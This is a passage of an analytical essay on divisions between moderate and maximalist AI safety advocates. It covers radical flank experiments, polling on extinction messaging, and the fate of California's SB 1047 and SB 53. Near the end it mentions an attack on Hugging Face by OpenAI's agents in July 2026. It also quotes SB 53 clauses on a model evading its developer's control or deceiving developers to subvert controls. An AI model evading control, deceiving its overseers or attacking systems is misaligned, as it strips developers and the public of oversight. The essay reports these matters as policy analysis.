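Moderates gained access to decision-makers in government and in the companies. In 2023 the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created a year earlier, was paying the salaries of fellows in key Senate offices. The three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Those offices probably would not have accepted fellows from PauseAI. But the access also brought suspicion, because critics treated the fellows as part of a billionaire's influence network.

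ControlAI's experience suggests that politicians will listen to blunter advocates too. Policy experts warned the group that lawmakers could not bear to hear about extinction or binding regulation. By early 2026 it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had supported its campaign. ControlAI says it has also briefed over 100 members of Congress and their staff. It tells them that superintelligence needs a global prohibition.

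A critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons on the British list. The other people on it sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic searched for five of the MPs online and found that just one had spoken about superintelligence. A motion about the dangers of chatbots had attracted 33 MPs, so a few dozen signatures may only show that some MPs dislike AI. Alfour pointed to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, and the critic answered that the Lords debate between five and ten subjects every working day.

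The statement was also moderate. In it, the lawmakers cited the warning about extinction and asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but they also praised specialised AI for boosting growth. ControlAI wants to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, but the lawmakers didn't commit to that. Alfour has good evidence that advocates can mention extinction to politicians without losing their attention, but much less that politicians will accept a maximalist demand.

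Moderates gained less credibility with their opponents than they might have hoped. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies call the whole AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has also become a target because of its long association with effective altruism. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that the movement's name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", distancing the funder from a label that many moderates share.

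The moderate approach is easier to credit for recruitment. The funder bulletin lists 70 full-time staff working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving alone, and a moderate can take a job at an AI company without giving up the cause. But one reader of Elmore's essay thought her angry tone was very effective at attracting people disillusioned with effective altruism, and those people would never have joined a moderate group.

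### How much of the division comes from distancing

Staying away from an ally counts as distancing if the reason for it would disappear once nobody was watching. Most of the reasons people gave for not endorsing PauseAI would remain, such as the belief that a unilateral pause would help China or that a billion parameters is an absurd limit. Fear of hostile quotations and embarrassment about protests would disappear. Most anonymous donors to PauseAI's British branch would presumably be happy to give their names if nobody was watching.

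The same test is harder to apply to money. PauseAI US received nothing in SFF's main round in 2024, although the man who finances SFF wants off-switches for AI. A general dislike of stopping AI can't explain that refusal, which may only mean that other applicants looked stronger. A reader of Elmore's essay wrote that grant refusals in general are consistent with anything from strong opposition to a near miss. Disagreement over strategy, the limits of Good Ventures and a wish to stay respectable could all have contributed to Coefficient Giving's decision, and its public statements don't show how much each one mattered.

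Distancing explains the loss of trust less than it explains the loss of money or endorsements. Shlegeris had written warmly about the radicals and their projects, and Yudkowsky still answered him with contempt. Elmore's anger began with a refusal in 2023, and she directed some of it at people who agreed with her. If a funder had published its reasons for refusing to fund pause campaigns, she would not have been satisfied, but everyone else could have judged whether she was right.

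## Experiments and polls on radical AI messages

Moderates who kept away from PauseAI and activists who resented them for it were both guessing how outsiders react to a radical ally. Social scientists have studied these reactions in other movements since the 1980s, and more recently researchers have tested how people respond to warnings that AI could cause extinction. No study appears to have shown people a maximalist AI group and a moderate one together, so the best evidence about distancing comes from campaigns over civil rights, animals and oil.

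### Contrast and contamination

The radical flank effect, which some supporters of the data center bill were counting on, can help or hurt moderates. People may find the moderates reasonable compared with the radicals (contrast), or they may assume that everyone in the movement resembles the radicals (contamination). Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes might have made a testing law look modest or made everyone who worries about AI look dangerous.

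Waging Nonviolence (2022) reports that Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. According to Social Change Lab, a London group that researches protest, he concluded that radical organisations had brought white donors' money to moderate ones such as the NAACP, and that there had been no white backlash. He counted the Southern Christian Leadership Conference under Martin Luther King as radical, though few people would now call King an extremist.

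The main evidence that radicals can damage their wider movement comes from six experiments on causes including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people identified less with a cause after learning that its supporters had used extreme forms of protest. But other researchers have found damage only to the activists' own standing. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, that compared a peaceful rally with a blockade and spray paint. The blockade hurt the activists' standing, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement. Joly similarly found that people disliked climate protesters who obstruct the public, but that this didn't significantly change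 support for the protesters' goals.

### Demands and tactics

Haines's donation records can't show what caused what, since radicals sometimes turn to extreme tactics because the moderates are already winning. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) avoided this problem in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* by running two online experiments with 2,772 people in total.

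In the climate experiment, 1,656 people read about two invented groups. The first wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. It either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Each person read one of the four combinations. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group that lobbied governments and held peaceful demonstrations. The animal rights experiment, with 1,116 people, worked the same way, except that the violent group poured blood and entrails over meat trucks.

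The table gives average support for the moderate group, depending on what people had read about the other one.

| The other group's demands and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical demands, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

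Across both kinds of demand, radical tactics raised average support for the moderates from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate experiment and from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights one. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). People also said they were more willing to sign the moderate climate group's petition or attend its events. Contrast probably explains the effect, because people rated the moderates' tactics as less radical after reading about stones and bottles, even though the description of the moderates hadn't changed. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats, and there was no sign that radical tactics reduced support for climate policy.

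Radical demands had no reliable effect on support for the moderates. The second row of the table is the closest match to MIRI and PauseAI, which make radical demands but use lawful tactics. Moderates scored slightly higher in that row than in the first in both experiments, but gaps that small could easily be due to chance, because only about 280 people read each version of the animal rights text and about 410 read each version of the climate text.

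The demands did hurt the group that made them. Support for the first animal rights group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals instead of improving farms. Radical tactics reduced its support by only half as much, from 3.94 to 2.99. If AI advocacy works the same way, a call for a permanent worldwide ban will make the people calling for it unpopular but have little effect on support for moderates. That would disappoint maximalists who hope to make testing laws look modest, but it would also give moderates less reason to fear being associated with them.

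There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to AI. First, the demands in these experiments differed less than the tactics did. On the 100-point scale, people rated the climate group's radical demand 26 points more radical than its moderate one, while the gap between the tactics was 46 points, so a stronger demand might have had an effect. Second, Yudkowsky's op-ed blurred the line between demands and tactics, because he demanded that governments be willing to use force. Some readers may have reacted to it as they would to activists who throw stones.

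### What disowning the radicals might do

The moderate groups in these experiments never mentioned the radicals. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates who explicitly separate themselves might gain more from the contrast, and that opponents could shrink the gain, or even turn it into a loss, by convincing people that the two groups are one. Marc Andreessen did something like this in 2023 when he described everyone from pause supporters to advocates of airstrikes as a single cult. If both suggestions are right, distancing helps moderates because it answers such opponents. The experiments tested neither suggestion.

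The experiments also favoured contrast, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Someone who hears about a firebombing in April and a testing bill in September may remember only that both involved AI. In the climate experiment, part of the moderates' gain came from a belief that other people approved of them. Once the researchers controlled for that belief, radical tactics had a slightly negative effect, which is a small sign of contamination.

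A later pair of experiments had less consistent results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people a fake newspaper article about a protest. The protest was about cuts to sustainable catering at a British university in one experiment (485 participants) and fracking in the United States in the other (455 participants). The presence of radicals increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, but only reduced support for the radicals in the American one. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics.

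An experiment on AI would be easy to design along the same lines. Participants would first read about an organization that wants either voluntary standards or a worldwide ban, and that either lobbies politicians or chains the doors of a company's office. They would then all read about a second organization that wants mandatory testing, and half would also read that it had publicly condemned the first. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, researchers would need about 800 people in each group they compare, which is well within the range of the studies above.

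### The blockade of London's motorway

From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the pollster YouGov survey a representative sample of the public before and after the protests. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second. In a study published in final form in 2024, the researchers looked for changes in support for Friends of the Earth, an older and much more moderate environmental group.

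Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 percent to 52.9 percent, an increase the researchers equate to 1.75 million people. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth. James Ozden, who founded the lab, told Grist that it was "like a good-cop, bad-cop approach".

The blockade probably explains only part of that rise. The researchers estimated that a one-point increase in awareness of Just Stop Oil went with a 0.09-point increase in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for an increase of about 0.02 points in average support, but the actual increase was 0.06. By this estimate, the blockade produced about a third of the gain, or less than one of the 2.6 percentage points.

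The United Nations climate conference, COP27, was also going on during the survey, and its news coverage could explain much of the rest. The researchers replied that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, so the cause must have been more specific than climate news. That is reasonable, though people who follow the news closely could have heard more about both organisations. The survey also asked about the two groups one after the other, which may have sharpened the contrast.

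The result on policy should worry moderates more, because an AI group that wants a law passed gains little if people like the group more but don't change their minds about the law. Support for climate policies rose over the fortnight, but the researchers found no sign that the blockade caused the rise. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were slightly less likely to have become more supportive of the policies, although this could be chance. There were also signs of polarisation, with people who already disliked environmental groups moving against climate policy and supporters moving in favour.

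### What the effect would be worth

Suppose that half of the adults in a country support a moderate group that campaigns for AI testing. If opinions follow a bell curve and every adult has just read about activists who attack property, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations, the size that Simpson and colleagues found, would raise the group's support from 50 to about 55.6 percent. If only one adult in five had heard of the activists, and the effect didn't fade, support would rise by about 1.1 points, or about 550,000 people in a country with 50 million adults. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so the group probably couldn't detect the change, and nearly all of the new supporters would have done nothing except answer a survey differently.

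The calculation also assumes radical tactics. Stop AI has used some, but most maximalists haven't, so the experiments give them no reason to expect even this much. A moderate group could also lose far more than one point if somebody committed murder in the cause's name, which this kind of experiment can't test.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics of the AI safety movement say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to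 keep the tone consistent. A control group read no headlines.

Extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment they increased it by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The drop did not recur in the third. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction.

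Hoes is unlikely to have biased the result towards people who worry about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that she announced it with a dismissive remark about "sci-fi doom". But the experiments test only part of the critics' complaint. Even if people can worry about both kinds of risk at once, a legislative committee that spends its month on superintelligence has no time left for facial recognition. The headlines described a danger without demanding a halt, so the results don't show how people react to maximalist policies.

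### Extinction against jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared warnings about extinction with other warnings about AI. They wanted to find out which messages would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

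Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues think people push away reminders of death, misjudge how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to care about something unconnected to their own lives. They recommend building public pressure around jobs and children, then using it to get rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

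The method only ranks messages against each other, so choosing a message about jobs over one about extinction doesn't mean that the extinction message has no effect, let alone that it puts people off AI regulation. With three messages per theme, the wording of a single one can also matter a lot. A line about an AI therapist lowered the results for the whole mental health theme. The researchers ran the test before the events of 2026, and extinction may seem less abstract to people who have since read about OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face or about Jacob Coxon's resignation.

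This finding supports one criticism of maximalists. If people respond to concerns about jobs and children, a campaign that talks only about everyone dying leaves out its most persuasive arguments. The criticism also applies to moderates, because rules that require testing AI for dangerous abilities are justified mainly by the same distant catastrophes.

### A maximalist in front of an audience

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the probabilities that 89 people gave, before and after the event, for AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

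The average answer rose by six points, and 61 percent of the audience didn't change their answer. The median rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. Those who knew little about the subject moved most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

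This is a more careful test than sending the TIME op-ed to four friends, but it has no control group. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in its title, and was already about ten times as worried as the typical AI researcher. About 180 people came, and 40 of them answered only the first survey, so anyone who left because they disliked the talk would be missing from the results. The results show that a maximalist can persuade interested newcomers without alienating them, but they are weak evidence about people who would never have come. The survey also had no question about whether people wanted a ban.

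### What people tell pollsters

The same survey asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, and 93 percent did before the talk. For comparison, Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70 percent agreed, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40 percent did. Because the statement contains no policy proposal, agreement with it doesn't show whether the public prefers the maximalists' demands or the moderates'.

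*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in a 2023 American survey, 47.9 percent agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and 57.2 percent agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". These figures total more than 100 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, some must have agreed with both. They may have expected humans to cause their own extinction using AI they controlled. More likely, some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which is a good reason not to treat 47.9 percent as the share of Americans who expect AI to cause human extinction.

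The wording of a policy also affects its support. In the 2023 survey that came up in the argument over Clare's essay, a pause on AI research had less support than regulation, but its supporters still outnumbered its opponents by about two to one. That result contradicts the claim that a pause is unpopular, although respondents didn't have to consider China or the cost to the economy before answering.

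The more serious problem for both wings is that people think little about the subject. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Roughly 60 percent said they were concerned about losing control of AI, 57 percent about its effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on human relationships. But when pollsters asked people to name important problems, AI came below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. A Reuters/Ipsos poll the same year found that 71 percent of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

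People can favour strict rules on AI and still choose whom to vote for based on other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public cares little about an issue, officials and organised interests decide it.

### Lawmakers and officials

All of these studies questioned members of the public, who are in a different position from the people who write AI laws. A senator's adviser may have dealt with the Center for AI Safety for years, and would then already have an opinion of it before reading a paragraph about a radical group. Unlike survey participants, lawmakers also have to consider how opponents will describe their votes, for example in attack ads linking a moderate group they supported to airstrikes.

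Just Stop Oil's later history shows that politicians can behave very differently from survey participants. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines British newspapers and opinion polls over the three years of the group's campaign. The group got more coverage than Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, but in a survey of 250 people, only 17 could describe its demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, reasonably accurately. Most of the others had heard of the group.

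The opposition Labour Party also wanted to stop new licences, but its leaders distanced themselves from the protesters and called them "pathetic". The Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, still called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. Conservative voters accounted for most of the change. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments, especially about depending on Russian energy, influenced these voters more than the protests did. By February 2025 supporters of a ban outnumbered opponents again.

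Ministers and newspapers also used Just Stop Oil to justify harsher protest laws. When the researchers asked in 2023 how courts should punish non-violent but disruptive protest, only 29 percent of people chose prison. A year later, a majority approved of the long sentences for Just Stop Oil activists in a survey that asked about them specifically. An experiment that measures support for a moderate group would miss both effects, because politicians used the radicals against a rival party in one case and to change the law in the other.

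Berglund and colleagues conclude that surveys of real events support the flank effect only "to a very small extent". They also think it is impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without Just Stop Oil. Labour kept its policy on licences and won the 2024 election.

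## AI safety bills and the charge of extremism

In 2024, opponents of a California AI safety bill tried to discredit it by tying it to predictions of doom, much as British ministers tied a moderate policy on oil licences to Just Stop Oil. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February. In August it passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to a legal summary by Bustamante. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed a weaker bill of Wiener's, SB 53.

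### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered new versions of those models made with over $10 million of further training. No model on the market was that big when Wiener introduced the bill.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was meant to prevent "critical harm". That included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on vital infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million of damage. It also included equally serious harm from an AI that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

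Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan that described its tests and when it would shut the model down. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year, and it had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that barely qualified, the maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

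The bill's demands were moderate. It did not require developers to get a licence or limit the size of their models, and it let them decide whether a model was safe enough to release, though they might have to defend that decision in court.

Three groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped draft and promote it: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS); Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits the progressive group with a plan for a public computing cluster, which had little to do with catastrophic risk.

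### The attack on the sponsors

Opponents of SB 1047 emphasized its sponsors' beliefs. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball wrote that CAIS had drafted the bill "in all but name". He described a "doomer echo chamber" of policy groups funded by effective altruists, whose members, he said, mostly wanted to put themselves in charge of AI. Ball also listed harsher proposals from people worried about AI. CAIS had once suggested strict rules for models trained with a thousandth of the computing power in SB 1047's threshold, and the startup Conjecture wanted to outlaw advanced AI development outside a single international body.

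Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quoted the 2023 statement on extinction as an example of the one-sided stories that had swayed legislators, and warned that "California radicals" might dictate the country's future. The newsletter From the New World accused "unscientific Doomer billionaires" of paying CAIS's salaries.

Neither Ball nor Reason mentioned Yudkowsky or airstrikes. They could point instead to CAIS's own sentence about extinction, which moderates had felt safe signing, so condemning Yudkowsky more loudly would not have protected CAIS from this attack. Ball did use more extreme proposals to suggest where the bill might lead, but one of them came from CAIS itself.

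Some of this criticism was fair. Voters are entitled to know who helped write a bill, and Ball pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, had co-founded a company that might have sold compliance services under it. After Pirate Wires reported this, Hendrycks said he would give up his stake. But a sponsor's opinion about extinction doesn't affect whether outside audits are a good idea.

The sponsors answered that the bill didn't depend on that opinion. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for CAIS's lobbying arm, told KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that people could support it without finding "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible, and mentioned hackers and biological weapons instead. Wiener (2024) didn't mention extinction in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to two investment firms that opposed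 the bill. He called the bill a "light touch" approach that required companies to do the safety testing they had already promised.

### Liability, cost and open models

Many opponents of California's bill did not attack the safety movement. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called the bill well-meaning and offered to work with Wiener on a better one. She argued that developers can't predict every misuse of their models, so liability would make them too cautious. She also thought the shutdown requirement would "devastate" open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, and hurt the university researchers who depend on it.

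Li was wrong about the shutdown requirement. It applied only to models the developer still controlled, and Wiener had already amended the bill to make this clear. Her worry about liability was more serious. Developers had to take reasonable care over their own models and over copies that other people modified, unless those people spent a great deal on the changes. Somebody who downloads an open model can cheaply remove its safeguards, so a company such as Meta might have decided that releasing its best models was no longer worth the legal risk. Small companies and universities below the threshold would then have lost access to them. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, law professor Mark Lemley thought compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers even after the amendments.

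Supporters could reply that this was the purpose of the rule. If terrorists could turn an open model into a weapons adviser, its maker was the only party the state could realistically regulate, since the terrorists were unlikely to comply with California law. Whether the rule's burdens were justified depended on how likely such misuse was, and people who agreed about superintelligence could still disagree about that.

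Other objections were false. Y Combinator, a startup investment firm, said developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that only people who deliberately lied to the government risked prison. In August he removed the perjury penalty anyway, along with a proposed new regulator and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred.

Predictions of economic ruin were exaggerated too. According to Astral Codex Ten, four big AI stocks rose by about 0.5 percent on average the day after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a one in three chance of becoming law, so the stocks should have risen more if investors had expected disaster. But the share prices of giant companies don't show how the bill would have affected the startups and university laboratories that Li was worried about.

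The practical objections spread more widely than the insults. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Li as one of the world's leading AI thinkers. Astral Codex Ten complained that nobody mentioned Li's own AI company, which had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against the bill.

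### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large one would face strict standards even when it did something trivial. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

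Governor Gavin Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He did not call the bill's sponsors extremists.

Newsom's first objection is hard to take at face value, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, focuses more narrowly on the biggest models than the bill he vetoed. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and reserves its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Astral Codex Ten suggested that he was doing a favour for rich allies, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election. That is possible, though the evidence is only that Conway lobbied and that Newsom owed him something. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, gave KQED a more ordinary explanation, that Sacramento officials couldn't judge the technical claims,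 heard many people in the industry predict harm, and may have thought a veto was safer.

The talk of doom may have hurt the bill less directly. Two weeks before the veto, Newsom said he was weighing which risks were "demonstrable" and which were hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024). Critics such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng had been calling the bill's risks "purely hypothetical" for months. CAIS's sponsorship made the bill easier to dismiss in this way, even though the bill dealt with weapons and cyberattacks. But Newsom also said he worried that California would lose its dominance in AI, a concern he would have had whoever sponsored the bill.

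### The weaker bill of 2025

After the veto of SB 1047, some supporters warned the industry that its next opponents would be unions and anti-technology activists, who would want much harsher rules. Ball urged the supporters not to ally with these groups and to break the bill into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules or whistleblower protection. Astral Codex Ten replied that SB 1047 had already been the compromise.

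Wiener's next bill, SB 53, looked a lot like Ball's suggestion. He introduced it in February 2025 and later shaped it to fit a report by a group of experts Newsom had appointed, including Li. The report, released that June, recommended transparency and whistleblower protection. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that the group mostly repeated the policies Newsom had vetoed but avoided any serious discussion of liability.

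| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developer may not release them | Developer publishes how it assesses and manages the risk |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million |

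Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists more than a dozen changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Legislators removed an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also let companies keep their risk assessments of internal models confidential. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that opponents had objected to the early whistleblower protections and that the final law contained a much reduced version.

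SB 53 still constrains large developers more than a purely voluntary policy would. They must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and if they change one, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. This makes it harder for them to abandon a promise quietly.

Opposition to SB 53 was much quieter. Trade groups complained to Wiener's office about paperwork and trade secrets. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), although OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt companies that had signed similar European or federal agreements. Anthropic endorsed it. Even Ball, who had written about "doomerism" a year earlier, told Transformer that the bill was worth doing.

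New York and Illinois later passed laws too. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. New York's law is still somewhat stricter than California's because it keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office to oversee developers.

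### Whether sponsors avoided the word "extinction"

Supporters took care to present SB 53 as an ordinary measure. Newsom praised its "commonsense guardrails" in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, said the bill reflected "a common-sense consensus" and turned AI companies' own promises into law. Economic Security Project (2025), the parent organisation of another sponsor, emphasised public access to computing.

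Secure AI Project had replaced CAIS's lobbying arm as the third sponsor of SB 53. This looks like distancing, but nobody involved has said that it was, and CAIS may have had other priorities. Any effort to shed the doomer label was only partial, since Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 for CAIS, was now defending SB 53 as Encode's top lawyer.

Calvin's remark about terminators is the best evidence that sponsors chose their words with the charge of extremism in mind. The remark dates from 2024, and the findings at the start of SB 1047 also referred to weapons, not extinction, so careful language can't explain why SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 failed. Legislators also kept the movement's central fear in SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer, and companies must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if it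 does so outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky would recognise the danger in both clauses, but he would consider an incident report a poor response.

### The charge in Washington

Federal officials made the charge more bluntly than Newsom did. In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to capture its regulators and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. Sriram Krishnan's post about "doomers" after the April 2026 firebombing and the Defense Department's slogan against effective altruism that September were similarly blunt.

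The effect of this language on policy is harder to establish. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that the administration and leading Republicans already wanted to stop states from regulating AI when Newsom signed SB 53. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the moratorium's supporters soon tried again. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order cited the burden of complying with fifty different sets of rules and a fear that states would force ideological bias into AI models. Its example was a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which does not address extinction.

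The doomer charge accompanied a policy that had other justifications and plenty of industry support. The charge may have helped to discredit Anthropic, the one big developer that had backed SB 53, but it didn't stop New York Governor Kathy Hochul from signing the RAISE Act later in the same month as Trump's order.

### Why the later bills passed

The simplest explanation for the later successes is that the bills were weaker. California offers a good comparison because Wiener and Newsom were involved both times and two of the three sponsors were the same. Between the two bills, liability for catastrophes disappeared, then audits, and the opposition shrank. New York's governor also insisted on a weaker text before she signed. If this explanation is right, a new bill with SB 1047's audits and ban on dangerous releases would still fail.

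The timing doesn't fit well with the maximalists' view that they widened the range of acceptable opinion and so made a reporting law look mild. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown in 2023, but Newsom still vetoed SB 1047, which was already a milder option. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025, after the legislature had finished with SB 53, so it could only have influenced Newsom in the final two weeks before he signed the bill.

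Campaigners on jobs and discrimination may have produced a stronger radical flank effect than those calling for AI to be shut down. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) counted 1,093 AI bills in the 50 states that year, many of them from people with no interest in superintelligence. A company facing all of these, and the threat of an alliance between safety advocates and unions, might well have preferred a law that mostly required it to publish documents it already had.

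The remaining possible explanation is AI incidents. Dramatic ones, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, came too late to explain the outcomes in California or New York. The incidents that worried the public in 2025 mostly involved chatbots and suicidal teenagers, which SB 53 does not address. The companies' own tests are a more plausible explanation. In its case for SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's office cited reports from developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, of worrying jumps in dangerous abilities. Anthropic had also activated its ASL-3 safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025. These developments weakened the objection that the risks were "purely hypothetical".

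The weaker bills explain most of what happened in 2025, in my judgement of the record, but the later period could change the picture.

The passage of a strong bill after the Hugging Face attack, with audits and a power to block releases, would be evidence against the idea that only weak bills can succeed. The maximalists could claim some credit if such bills passed mainly in states where PauseAI or ControlAI had campaigned hard, but the attack would be the more likely cause if they passed everywhere at about the same time. Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposal to let the federal government block dangerous models may provide a similar test in Congress.

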